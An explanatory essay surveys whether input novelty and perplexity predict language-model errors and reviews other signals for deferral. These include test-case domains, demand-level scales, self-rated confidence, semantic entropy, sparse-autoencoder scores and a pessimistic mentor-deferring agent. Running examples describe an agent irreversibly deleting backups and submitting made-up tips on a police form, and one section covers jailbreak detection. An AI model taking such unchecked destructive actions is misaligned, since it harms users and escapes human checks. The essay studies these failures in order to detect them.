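These models also answered from memory. When a retrieval system added a relevant document to the prompt, the model depended less on having seen many such documents in training. An assistant that can search the web should therefore make fewer of these errors, and a rare name in the question is weaker evidence that it will make one.

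### Different wordings of one request

Perplexity can be measured without a corpus. *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (Gonen, Iyer and colleagues, 2022) used it to compare prompts. The researchers wrote a few prompts for each task, then generated about a hundred paraphrases with GPT-3 and by translating the prompts into other languages and back. OPT-175B, an open model from Meta, sorted news stories into categories with 41% accuracy when the prompt was "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71% when it contained the phrase "the most accurate label for this news article". Across all 108 wordings for this task, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.77, so the model generally did better with wordings to which it assigned higher probability.

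On the other six classification tasks, the correlation for the same model ranged from −0.51 to 0.18. It was slightly positive for judging film reviews and spotting offensive tweets, meaning more surprising prompts tended to work better.

Each of these perplexities is averaged over 1,000 inputs that share the same prompt wording. Gonen and colleagues used them to choose prompts and gained about two percentage points of accuracy on average. But the averages don't show which of the 1,000 news stories the model will get wrong, so a system couldn't use them to decide which stories to defer on.

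### Three kinds of rarity in one cipher

The string experiments described earlier turned APPLE into NCCYR with rot-13, a shift cipher that moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) explains why shift ciphers are useful for separating rarity from difficulty. Longer shifts take more steps, but both short and long shifts can be common. Tutorials use shifts of 1 and 3, and internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers.

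McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode sentences written in a shift cipher with each shift from 1 to 25, stating the shift and giving an example each time. It decoded 82% of the sentences correctly for a shift of 1, 76% for a shift of 3, and about 50% for a shift of 13, but less than 3% for every other shift, including 2% for a shift of 2. Difficulty can't explain the low score for a shift of 2, which should be about as hard as a shift of 1 or 3.

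They also varied how probable the sentences were, while keeping the shift at 13. This separates the rarity of the task, the correct output and the input, which people conflate when they call a request unfamiliar.

| What varied | Common or probable | Rare or improbable |
|---|---|---|
| The task: decoding a shift of 13 or of 2 | 51% | 2% |
| The output: decoding into a likely or an unlikely sentence | 51% | 13% |
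| The input: encoding a likely or an unlikely sentence | 21% | 11% |

Input probability had the smallest effect. For GPT-4, it had no statistically significant effect on reversing a list of words, translating into Pig Latin or forming acronyms. On counting tasks, its effects were mostly tiny and not always in the same direction.

In the same data, input novelty does even worse at predicting errors when rot-13 decoding is compared with encoding. The two are the same operation, because shifting a letter by 13 twice brings back the original. GPT-4 got 51% right when decoding gibberish into English, but only 21% when encoding English into gibberish. Perplexity would rate the decoding inputs as much more novel, although the model handled them better. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds, a novelty score that ranked every gibberish input above every English one would have an AUROC of about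 0.34 for finding errors, counting ties as half, which is well below chance.

McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to how language models learn. Whenever a model has no clear prediction for the next word, it favors probable text, so it makes more errors when the correct output is improbable. On this account, input probability should matter mainly when the model must have memorized a fact about that particular input, such as a person's birthday.

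A system can't measure the probability of the correct output before it has the answer, and the output it produces may not be much help. One sentence encoded with a shift of 12 should have decoded to "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but GPT-4 wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." That is fluent English, so its wording doesn't show that it is wrong.

### What changed with o1

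In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave it some of the same tests in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show …*. GPT-4 had correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 76% of the time and from the second letters 3% of the time. For o1-preview the figures were 100% and 99.9%.

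Output probability still affected o1's accuracy. On shift ciphers, o1 decoded 92% of the most probable sentences correctly and 47% of the least probable. Task rarity no longer had much effect on the original tests, perhaps only because o1 found them too easy. To check, McCoy and colleagues made two of them harder, and o1 did better on the more common version of each. It was clearly better at sorting words alphabetically than in reverse when every word began with "i", and better at decoding less probable sentences with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12.

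o1 also used far more reasoning tokens for second-letter acronyms, the rarer task, than for first-letter ones, although its accuracy was almost the same on both. A model that can reason for longer may therefore get an unfamiliar task right by using more tokens, and error rates alone would not show that the unfamiliarity had an effect.

Models have improved greatly since o1, and many can now run code. McCoy and colleagues suggested that running Python might overcome the problem, because a program decodes an improbable sentence as reliably as a probable one. The o1 results therefore probably overstate how much output probability matters for a 2026 assistant on this task. They are more relevant to tasks that no short program can do, such as reproducing an oddly worded clause from memory.

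### True and false statements in odd forms

Haller and colleagues, whose altered statements served earlier as a check on perplexity, mainly tested whether odd wording disturbs a model's internal representation of what is true. A model's activations usually differ between true and false statements, so a small classifier trained on the activations, called a probe, can tell the two apart. The probe's AUROC measures how well it separates them. Haller and colleagues trained linear and nonlinear probes on ten open models with up to 70 billion parameters, using four sets of statements. They also tested the models without a probe, by asking whether a statement was correct and comparing the probabilities of the two possible replies.

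All three methods separated plainly worded true and false statements almost perfectly in Llama 3.1 8B, with AUROCs of at least 0.96. Typos, stray punctuation and "Yoda" word order raised the average perplexity, and the AUROC fell roughly in proportion. The researchers had trained the probes on statements altered in the same way, so training only on clean text can't explain the fall. The conclusion also held when they measured familiarity by counting short token sequences in an open corpus instead of by perplexity.

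The size of the effect varied a lot. Gemma-3 4B, a small model from Google, hardly degraded on any of the four datasets. Llama 3.1 70B degraded faster than the 8-billion-parameter version when measured with the nonlinear probe, but asking the models directly suggested that larger models were slightly more robust. Translating the statements into French and Spanish did not measurably raise perplexity, yet the probe separated true from false statements even less well than the relationship between perplexity and degradation for other alterations would predict.

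For Llama 3.1 8B, the topics that seemed best covered in training were not the most robust to rewording. Questions about American history started with a lower perplexity than questions about electrical engineering, but their separability degraded sharply while the engineering questions remained separable. Haller and colleagues infer that training on more text may do little for robustness. This inference is shaky because they judged coverage by a topic's average perplexity and did not measure its share of the corpus. History questions also tend to be long, and the topics with the longest questions tended to be less robust.

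The study also mostly measures internal representations, not the answers that matter to users. Even its method of prompting the model directly tests whether the model recognizes a true statement, not whether it can answer a misspelled question. The strong models in Golsefid's tests handled misspelled arithmetic problems well, so a model may still answer correctly even if typos make its internal representations of true and false statements harder to separate. The main results also again compare averages over whole datasets, so they give little information about which individual statements a model gets wrong.

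### A worse answer without unusual text

A small change to a request can make the answer much worse, and novelty might seem to be the reason. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added a trivial rule to ordinary questions, such as not using commas or the word "the" in the answer. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's explanation of a topic shrank from 685 tokens to 297. In side-by-side comparisons across seven models, including GPT-4o-mini, the restricted answers were judged 14% to 48% less comprehensive than the unrestricted ones. They kept only about half of the factual claims.

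An answer without commas is unusual, so the models might have failed because they had seen little text like it. To test this, the researchers let each model answer freely and then asked it to rewrite the answer without commas. Llama and Mistral kept 96% and 91% of the original length, compared with about half when they had to avoid commas from the start, so they could write a full answer without commas. Qwen kept 59%, up from 13%.

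The researchers then measured how probable these texts were for the corresponding base models, which had gone through pretraining but not instruction tuning.

| Average perplexity under the base model | Free answer | Short answer under the rule | Full answer rewritten under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.0 | 5.6 | 5.1 |

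For Llama, the full answer without the forbidden token was only slightly less probable than the free answer, and it was more probable than the short answer the model actually gave. For Qwen, both restricted answers were much less probable than the free one, but the model again gave the less probable of the two under the base model. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a failure of planning rather than improbable text, although improbable text may be a secondary cause for Qwen.

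These perplexities were measured on answers rather than questions, and they come from only 20 pairs of prompt and rule per model. They also measure novelty relative to pretraining. The base models had no consistent trouble with the same rules, and Qwen's base model even wrote slightly better answers under them, so the weakness must come from instruction tuning. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning teaches a narrow set of answer templates, which become unusable when a common token is banned. But a request that fits none of these templates is arguably out-of-distribution for the instruction data, by the stage-by-stage definition of Wang and colleagues. The experiment is therefore good evidence that novelty relative to the pretraining data doesn't explain the weakness, but novelty relative to the instruction data still might.

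The failure was detectable before the model began its answer. A linear probe on the model's activations at the end of the prompt could predict much of the variation in the answer's length. But an engineer would have had to train the probe to find this warning sign, and the probe measured what the model was about to do, not how unusual the prompt was.

### Perplexity of an agent's own text

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested perplexity on long research tasks. Five open models, the largest being Kimi K2.6 with a trillion parameters, searched the web and read pages, using up to 80 tool calls per task. Their average success rate on each of the three benchmarks was between 32% and 50%. At each step, the researchers computed the perplexity of the text the model had just written and asked the model how confident it was.

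For Kimi K2.6, perplexity at the last step separated failed tasks from successful ones with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.58, compared with 0.79 to 0.82 for the model's stated confidence. This was the perplexity of the model's output, and the study did not measure how novel the questions were. The result is therefore evidence against a popular use of perplexity, predicting failure, and only indirectly evidence against using input novelty for the same purpose.

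Perplexity was also a weak predictor of failure for Kimi. On BrowseComp, a set of English questions whose answers are hard to find online, its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.85 for the two Qwen models and GLM-4.7. For DeepSeek-V3.2 it was 0.75 there, but slightly below chance on the other two benchmarks. The average over all 15 combinations of model and benchmark was about 0.67. Output perplexity clearly contains some information about failure, but an engineer would have to test the particular model and task to know how much.

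Timing matters more for deference. Halfway through a task, none of the signals had an average AUROC above 0.60. Li, Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to agents changing direction. On BrowseComp, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit change of approach, and the average was more than eight per run. A doubtful start is weak evidence about the outcome if the agent soon abandons that approach. A score computed from the question alone, before the first search, might still reflect that some questions are harder than others, but it couldn't account for which searches would turn up useful information.

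Shorter tasks can show the opposite pattern. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, tracked uncertainty through written reasoning about mathematics, science and code. In what they call committed failures, a model settles on a wrong approach early, and its uncertainty predicts failure best over the first part of the reasoning. Including the later text makes the prediction worse, because by then the model is fluently following the wrong approach. In other failures, uncertainty builds until the end, and predicting them requires the whole text. So the best time for an engineer to check a model's uncertainty depends on the kind of failure.

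Input novelty can also supplement the perplexity of an output. In selective generation, a system writes an answer and then either shows or withholds it. The 2022 study of summarization models mentioned earlier, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, proposed adding two percentile ranks, one for the output's perplexity and one for a feature-based novelty score, and withholding the items with the highest totals. Suppose one summary is at the 60th percentile for perplexity and its article is at the 95th for novelty, while another summary is at the 80th for perplexity and its article is at the 60th for novelty. The system would withhold the first summary before the second because its total is 155 rather than 140, even though its perplexity is lower.

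This combination suits a summarizer trained on one collection of news articles, because its developer has an obvious reference set. It can also catch the foreign news articles that output perplexity alone missed. For a general assistant, the developer would have to choose a reference set, and the combined score could easily penalize sonnets and telegrams that the model writes well.

### Resemblance to past failures

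A score computed from the prompt can predict errors if it measures something other than novelty. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, looked for prompts that occasionally lead to unsafe answers. Such failures are easy to miss. If a prompt fails with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing at least one failure in N independent attempts is

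$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

If a model fails on a prompt in 1% of attempts, five attempts will reveal a failure about 5% of the time, and 150 attempts about 78% of the time. Broadwater and Broadwater ran 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark five times each on two small open models. They trained a classifier to predict failures from the prompts' wording and meaning, ranked the prompts that had not yet failed using its predictions, and compared the ranking with a separate run of 150 attempts per prompt.

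For Qwen 2.5 7B, 16% of the prompts that had looked safe produced at least one unsafe answer in the longer run. Among the tenth that the classifier ranked as riskiest, 41% did, so checking only that tenth would have found about a quarter of the hidden failures. For Gemma 3n E4B, it would have found about 19%. These figures depend on an automatic judge, which agreed with a human rater on 80% of a sample of 200 answers.

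A much simpler score did nearly as well on Qwen. It measured a prompt's similarity to the five most similar prompts that had already failed, and the 10% of prompts it ranked riskiest contained 24% of the hidden failures. Unlike an input novelty score, it compares prompts with known failures instead of training data, so high similarity indicates danger rather than safety. It therefore requires someone to have observed and labelled failures first, and it gives no warning about a kind of failure that nobody has seen.

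### Which errors novelty can find

Novelty best predicts errors when a model must recall a rare fact without looking it up and the question contains the rare name. The evidence is causal and the effects are large, though they come from older models. An engineer running a model without search could reasonably have it defer, or at least say it is unsure, when a question concerns a person or place that rarely appears in public corpora. This rule would not flag questions about famous people, even when the fact in question is obscure.

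Novelty is a weaker predictor of errors when only the surface form of the input is odd. Typos and strange word order raise perplexity and disturb the internal representations of many small and medium-sized models, but stronger models often answer correctly anyway. A novelty score therefore detects the odd form reliably but predicts errors much less reliably. If the odd form is the only problem, correcting the spelling before the model reads the text would probably help more than handing the request to a person.

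Input novelty predicts errors poorly when a prompt asks for a rare procedure in plain words. "Form an acronym from the second letters" is hardly stranger English than the same request for the first letters, but GPT-4 was right 3% of the time with second letters and 76% with first letters. Novelty is also a poor predictor when the correct answer is improbable as text, when a word problem has an impossible premise, and when the outcome of a long task depends on what the agent finds along the way. The prompt can be ordinary in all of these cases, so lowering the novelty threshold would flag many harmless requests before it reached the ones that go wrong.

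## Other ways to locate incompetence

A plainly worded request for a rare procedure barely raises a novelty score, and the request to delete last month's backups doesn't raise it at all. Researchers have proposed several signals of incompetence that don't depend on distance from the training data. To be more useful than novelty, such a signal must warn of failure even when an input looks familiar, and before an agent acts or a person relies on the answer.

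### Comparing inputs with test cases

One option is to choose a different reference distribution. Makers of self-driving cars specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which they designed the car to drive, such as dry motorways in daylight. Outside those conditions the car should stop or hand back control, whatever images its vision system learned from. A company that uses a language model could likewise list the kinds of request it has tested the model on and send all others to a person.

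The company can inspect its own test cases, and unlike pretraining data they come with a record of whether the system succeeded. If the model handles n randomly chosen refund requests without a failure, then with 95% confidence its failure rate p on such requests satisfies

$$(1-p)^n \ge 0.05, \quad \text{or roughly} \quad p \le \frac{3}{n}$$

so 300 successes put the rate below about 1%. This holds only if later requests come from the same source as the tests.

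Passing a test case once can also be misleading, because the model may fail it on another attempt. In Broadwater and Broadwater's safety tests of Qwen 2.5 7B, 7.50% of answers were unsafe with five attempts per prompt and 7.54% with 150, so five attempts were enough to estimate the average risk accurately. But the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554. A company could know its overall failure rate and still be wrong about which requests are safe.

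A company deploying a model also has to decide which new requests are similar enough to the tested ones for the test results to apply. Suppose it has tested the model in ten languages and a customer writes in an eleventh. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) examined a similar problem by leaving out one language at a time and predicting models' scores in it from features of the language and the results in the others. The predictions were off by about 3.2 percentage points for a language's average difficulty and about 6.0 for a particular model's score in a particular language.

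Some individual predictions were far off. Apertus-70B, an open model, scored 23% in English when the method predicted 75%. English is presumably among the languages most familiar to any web-scale model, so a novelty score would not have predicted this failure. The language features accounted for 92% of the variance between languages but only 23% of the variance specific to a particular model in a particular language. Test results can therefore predict performance well beyond the tested range on average, but a company that uses only one model can't rely on that average.

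Unlike an input novelty score, an operational design domain can include facts about the situation as well as the wording. The condition "delete old backups only after a newer one opens correctly" would have prevented the loss in the earlier example. But someone has to think of the condition in advance, and the system needs a way to check it. If the tested task is listed only as "deleting old backups", the month with the corrupt files falls inside the tested range.

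### Matching a task's demands to a model's abilities

We can ask what answering a request requires, instead of comparing the request with earlier ones. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a four-step method called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels".

1. *Score the questions.* Written rubrics define 18 scales from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning or modelling other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two are the volume of work and how atypical the task is. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its scores agreed closely with the consensus of five people on a sample.
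2. *Measure the model.* The model answers all the questions. For each scale, the researchers keep the questions on which no other demand is higher and plot the model's success rate against the level of demand.
3. *Read off the abilities.* They fit a curve to each plot and define the model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Adding more hard questions to the test would lower the model's average score but hardly change this number.
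4. *Predict new results.* A small statistical model, the assessor, learns to predict success from a question's 18 demand levels and a nineteenth number for how hard the answer is to guess.

In a simplified example from the paper, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The demand on the second scale is well above the model's ability, so we should expect the model to fail because of that gap.

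Zhou and colleagues compared this assessor with two that work from the question's text. One used averaged word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other was a language model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict success. The table gives their average AUROCs for separating successes from failures across 15 models, weighted toward the stronger ones.

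| What the assessor uses | New questions from known tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The assessor that used word vectors could rely only on the questions' topics and wording. On known tasks it did nearly as well as the assessor that used demand levels, but it was useless on new benchmarks. For GPT-4o its AUROC there was 0.40, which is worse than chance. Averaged word vectors are a crude representation of a question, so a better one would probably do better, but the fine-tuned model's performance also dropped more than that of the demand-level assessor.

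The best results so far for predicting success on unfamiliar tasks from the question alone are in Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, which gives an accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The 88% is less impressive given that GPT-4o got 71% of the questions right, so always predicting success would have been 71% accurate for that model.

Prediction was harder for the strongest model, OpenAI's o1, for which the AUROC fell from 0.85 on known tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues blame a shortage of very hard questions, which gives an assessor few failures to learn from. In a 2026 essay, the ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since the first version. Those models would need harder scales, and agents would need scales for things that the text questions didn't measure.

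*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same demand levels as features of a prompt to predict risk before the model answers. This could also catch some failures on familiar-looking prompts, because a short, ordinary question can demand a lot of reasoning. But the scores depend on the scorer reading the question correctly. A scorer that missed the impossible premise in the problem about Tom's apples would rate it as easy subtraction, and the assessor would predict success. In the backups example, the wording is the same in both months, so the scorer gives it the same levels.

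### Asking the model

A model may also carry information about how likely it is to answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), with models of up to 52 billion parameters. In one method, the model generates an answer and then classifies it as true or false, and the probability it assigns to "true" serves as its confidence. In the other, the researchers trained the model to estimate from the question alone the probability that it would answer correctly, which they called P(IK), for "I know".

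P(IK) is estimated before the model answers, so it can inform a decision to defer. It also reflects the effect of added context on competence, which novelty misses. It rose when the researchers put relevant source material in the prompt, just as a model's competence with obscure fault codes rises when the user pastes in the manual. However, a model trained to estimate P(IK) on some tasks could only partly separate easy from hard questions on others, and its probabilities there were poorly calibrated, meaning they didn't match how often it was right. So P(IK) also has a reference distribution, the questions used to train it.

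Users of closed models often can't see the model's probabilities, so researchers now commonly ask the model for a rating in words or numbers. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT 5.2 mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on 38 tasks from coding to moral judgment. After each answer, the model rated seven things from 1 to 10, including its confidence, the effort the task took, its ability to do the task and how pleasant the task was.

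Confidence ratings were consistently too optimistic, and for most models another rating predicted failure better. Effort was most often the best predictor, followed by ability. Each model's best rating had an AUROC that was on average 7 to 10 percentage points higher than that of confidence, depending on model type and task difficulty. This overstates the advantage of the alternatives, because the researchers picked the best of several ratings after seeing the results. Still, effort came first too often for chance to be a likely explanation, and it was most useful on tasks that need a lot of reasoning. Pleasantness and the other emotional ratings added almost nothing.

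For an agent, a rating after the task may come too late to prevent harm, as when an assistant reports high effort only after deleting the backups. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also collected ratings before the task and found that effort and ability were again more reliable signals than confidence. For a system that only writes text, a later rating is soon enough, because the system can still withhold its answer. For the research agents described earlier, for example, confidence stated at the last step separated failures from successes much better than perplexity did.

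### Comparing the meanings of several answers

If a model is guessing, it will probably guess differently next time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). Their method draws several answers to the same question, groups the ones that mean the same thing and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model. If a share p(C) of the answers falls in group C, the semantic entropy is

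$$H = -\sum_C p(C)\log_2 p(C)$$

Suppose ten answers to "Where was Dante born?" all say "Florence" in different wordings. They form one group, so the entropy is 0. If four name Florence, three name Rome, and the other three each name a different city, the entropy is about 2.0 bits. Counting distinct wordings would not distinguish these cases, because a model can be quite certain of a fact and still phrase it in many ways.

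Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for finding wrong answers, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignores meaning. The models were from 2023 and had at most 70 billion parameters. The method doesn't refer to training data, so it can flag an ordinary question if the model is guessing at the answer. Generating ten answers takes several times as much computation as generating one, but the system can generate them all before it shows or does anything.

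Entropy across sampled answers doesn't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. If a model adds 27 and 62 in base 10 after being told to work in base 9, all ten answers will be 89 and the entropy will be 0. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method targets answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and that it doesn't cover errors a model has learned consistently, for example from false statements in its training data. Self-assessment can miss the same mistakes, because a model that overlooks "in base 9" while answering may overlook it again while rating its answer.

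These errors matter more than their share of the total suggests, because they occur when a model applies a plausible habit to an input that looks familiar. GPT-4's errors under changed rules and the answers models calculated for impossible word problems both seem to be errors of this kind, though measuring how often the models repeated the same answer would require a separate test.

An engineer also has to choose what to compare. Ten attempts at the police form might have produced ten different made-up tips and therefore high entropy, but ten harmless short stories from the same model would have had equally high entropy. The harm came from pressing "submit", and if the model did that in all ten attempts, comparing its actions would not have revealed the problem.

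### Unusual processing inside the model

A warning could instead come from the model's activations as it processes an input. *At the Edge of Understanding*, the study that trained a small model on typo-free stories, looked for such a warning with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognizable concept. The researchers expected an unfamiliar input to need more features than usual or to leave a larger error in the rebuilt activations.

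With a typo in every word, the autoencoder used nearly 30% more features than for the clean text, and the increase was almost proportional to the number of typos. The researchers combined the two signs into an "energy score":

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here x is the activation, x̂ is its reconstruction, and s is a typical reconstruction error. z_i is the strength of feature i, and p_i is how often that feature was active in training. A feature active half the time adds nothing to the score, while one active 1% of the time adds 4.6 per unit of strength.

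When 20% of the words had typos, the energy score separated altered from clean text with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.76 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.57 for entropy. At 80%, the energy score separated them almost perfectly. The score also responded to style, and by this measure Shakespeare was more unusual for the model than heavily misspelled stories. Passages of Shakespeare averaged 600, compared with 569 for stories with typos in half the words and 528 for clean stories.

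These results all measure unfamiliarity, in a setting designed to make it clear. The scores of clean and misspelled stories overlapped more for Llama 3.1 8B, whose pretraining data surely contained many typos. However, the researchers did link typos to errors by adding them to MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. With typos in 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 67% to 51% for Llama, from 82% to 75% for GPT-4o mini and from 91% to 86% for GPT-5-thinking-nano, although most of the last model's reasoning seemed to register the typos.

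But those are averages, like much of the evidence on perplexity. They don't show that Llama got the questions with the most extra features wrong. The growth in features also doesn't match the loss of accuracy well. GPT-4o mini lost about 13 points with typos in 75% of the words, and more than half of that loss had already appeared at 5%. If the number of its internal features grew in step with the typos, as the small model's did, a detector would have registered little change at 5%.

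The evidence is more direct for jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. These are often fluent role-play, so their wording needn't look strange. The researchers tested 9,938 of them on Llama, and 46% worked. A detector that used only the number of active features at the end of the prompt correctly classified about 68% of them as successful or unsuccessful. This accuracy is modest, but the detector predicts individual failures before the model starts its response.

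The researchers also trained Llama to bring the features of successful jailbreaks closer to those of unsuccessful ones, which cut the jailbreak success rate on new prompts to 7% and hardly changed the MMLU score. They tried the same method on questions about error-filled speech transcripts. Accuracy rose by 9 points on the transcripts but also by 8 on the clean originals, so most of that gain probably had little to do with unfamiliar input.

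### An agent that considers the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that decides when to ask for help without measuring how unusual an input looks. The agent has a mentor, such as a human, who can act in its place. It has a large collection of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about how observations and rewards follow from actions. As evidence arrives, the agent updates the probability w of each world-model by Bayes' rule.

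At every step it takes the most probable world-models until their probabilities add up to at least β, a number just below 1 that sets how pessimistic the agent is. Call this set M_β. The agent then looks for the plan π whose value is highest in the least favorable of these worlds:

$$V_{pess} = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in M_\beta} V_\nu^{\pi}$$

The agent compares this with an estimate of how well the mentor would do. To make that estimate, it samples a world-model and a model of the mentor according to their probabilities. It defers to the mentor if the mentor's estimated performance is higher by more than a small random margin.

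In the backup example, suppose the agent gives a probability of 92% to a world in which the newer backups are fine and 6% to one in which they're corrupt. Deleting the old files is worth 1 in the first world and 0 in the second. Keeping everything is worth 0.5 in both, because storage runs short. The mentor would check the files before acting, which takes time but is worth 0.8 in both.

With β = 0.9, only the first world counts, and the agent deletes the files because 1 is more than 0.8. With β = 0.95, both worlds count. Deleting is now worth 0 in the worst case, so the agent's own best plan is to keep everything, which is worth 0.5. The mentor's 0.8 is better, so the agent will normally defer. It defers because two plausible worlds disagree about the consequences of deleting and in one of them the result is bad, even though the request is worded exactly as it is every month.

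By watching the mentor, the agent can learn that opening a newer backup first works in every world it still considers plausible. Its own worst-case value then rises to 0.8, and it no longer has a reason to defer. Cohen and Hutter prove that, under their assumptions, the probability of deferring goes to zero and the agent comes to do at least as well as the mentor.

They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause a kind of event that has not happened before. The idea is to take the true world and change it so that the reward is zero forever once the event occurs. Until then, the two worlds predict exactly the same observations. By Bayes' rule, for a history h,

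$$\frac{w(\nu_1 \mid h)}{w(\nu_2 \mid h)} = \frac{w(\nu_1)}{w(\nu_2)} \cdot \frac{\nu_1(h)}{\nu_2(h)}$$

and the last factor is 1, so no amount of ordinary experience makes the disastrous version less plausible relative to the true one. If β is high enough, the set always includes it, and the agent avoids the event. The event must be simple enough to describe that the disastrous version had a reasonable probability to begin with.

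This design avoids several difficulties with novelty. It doesn't require defining a training distribution or a measure of likeness. An all-capitals telegram about a Python list needn't cause a deferral, because a good answer is the same in all the plausible worlds. The design also partly answers the objection of Li and colleagues that disagreement between models disappears as data accumulate, because the data can never distinguish between worlds that differ only in what hasn't happened yet.

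But these are properties of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. It must have a collection of world-models broad enough to include the true one, update all of them after every observation, and find the best plan against the worst of them. A large language model is a single set of weights, with no list of world-models and their probabilities. Engineers can train several networks and use their disagreement as a substitute, which takes several times the computation. But networks trained on the same web data may share the same habits and all give the same wrong answer, such as 89 in base 9, leaving no disagreement to detect. If the collection is large but carelessly chosen, some model in it will predict disaster for almost any action, and the agent will ask about everything. The mentor also has to be competent, which is hard to arrange for tasks that no available person can do.

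### Diagnosing the kind of shift

Handing over to a person is only one response to incompetence. Wang and colleagues want a system to work out what is wrong, then choose a remedy. It should search to answer a question about yesterday's news and use a calculator to multiply two twenty-digit numbers. It may need to split other requests into parts, and for some it should abstain or escalate to a human. It then checks the result and tries another remedy if the check fails.

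The case for outside resources is strong, because adjusting a model's weights cannot supply a fact missing from both its training data and the data used for the adjustment. A private document or yesterday's election result therefore has to come from outside the model. Wang and colleagues also point out that people can inspect a retrieved page or a calculator's output but have nothing to inspect when a model answers wrongly from memory. They concede that searches and tools introduce their own failures.

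To choose between a search and a calculator, the system must already have detected that its own answer would be bad and why, which is the signal this line of work has been trying to find. Wang and colleagues list telling the kinds of shift apart as an open research problem that gets harder when nobody can fully observe the training data. They respond to the complaint that the full procedure is slow by running it only when the first step flags an input as out-of-distribution and letting everything else through on a fast path, which makes the problem worse. The question about Tom's apples and the request to delete the backups would probably both take the fast path, without the later check that might have caught the mistake.

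Some remedies don't require knowing whether an input is novel. A program can recognize a date after the model's training cutoff or a multiplication with many digits, and a company can require a search or a calculator for every such request. The company can also require a check before every irreversible action, even a routine one. These rules cover only the failures that someone foresaw, but they work just as well when the input looks ordinary.
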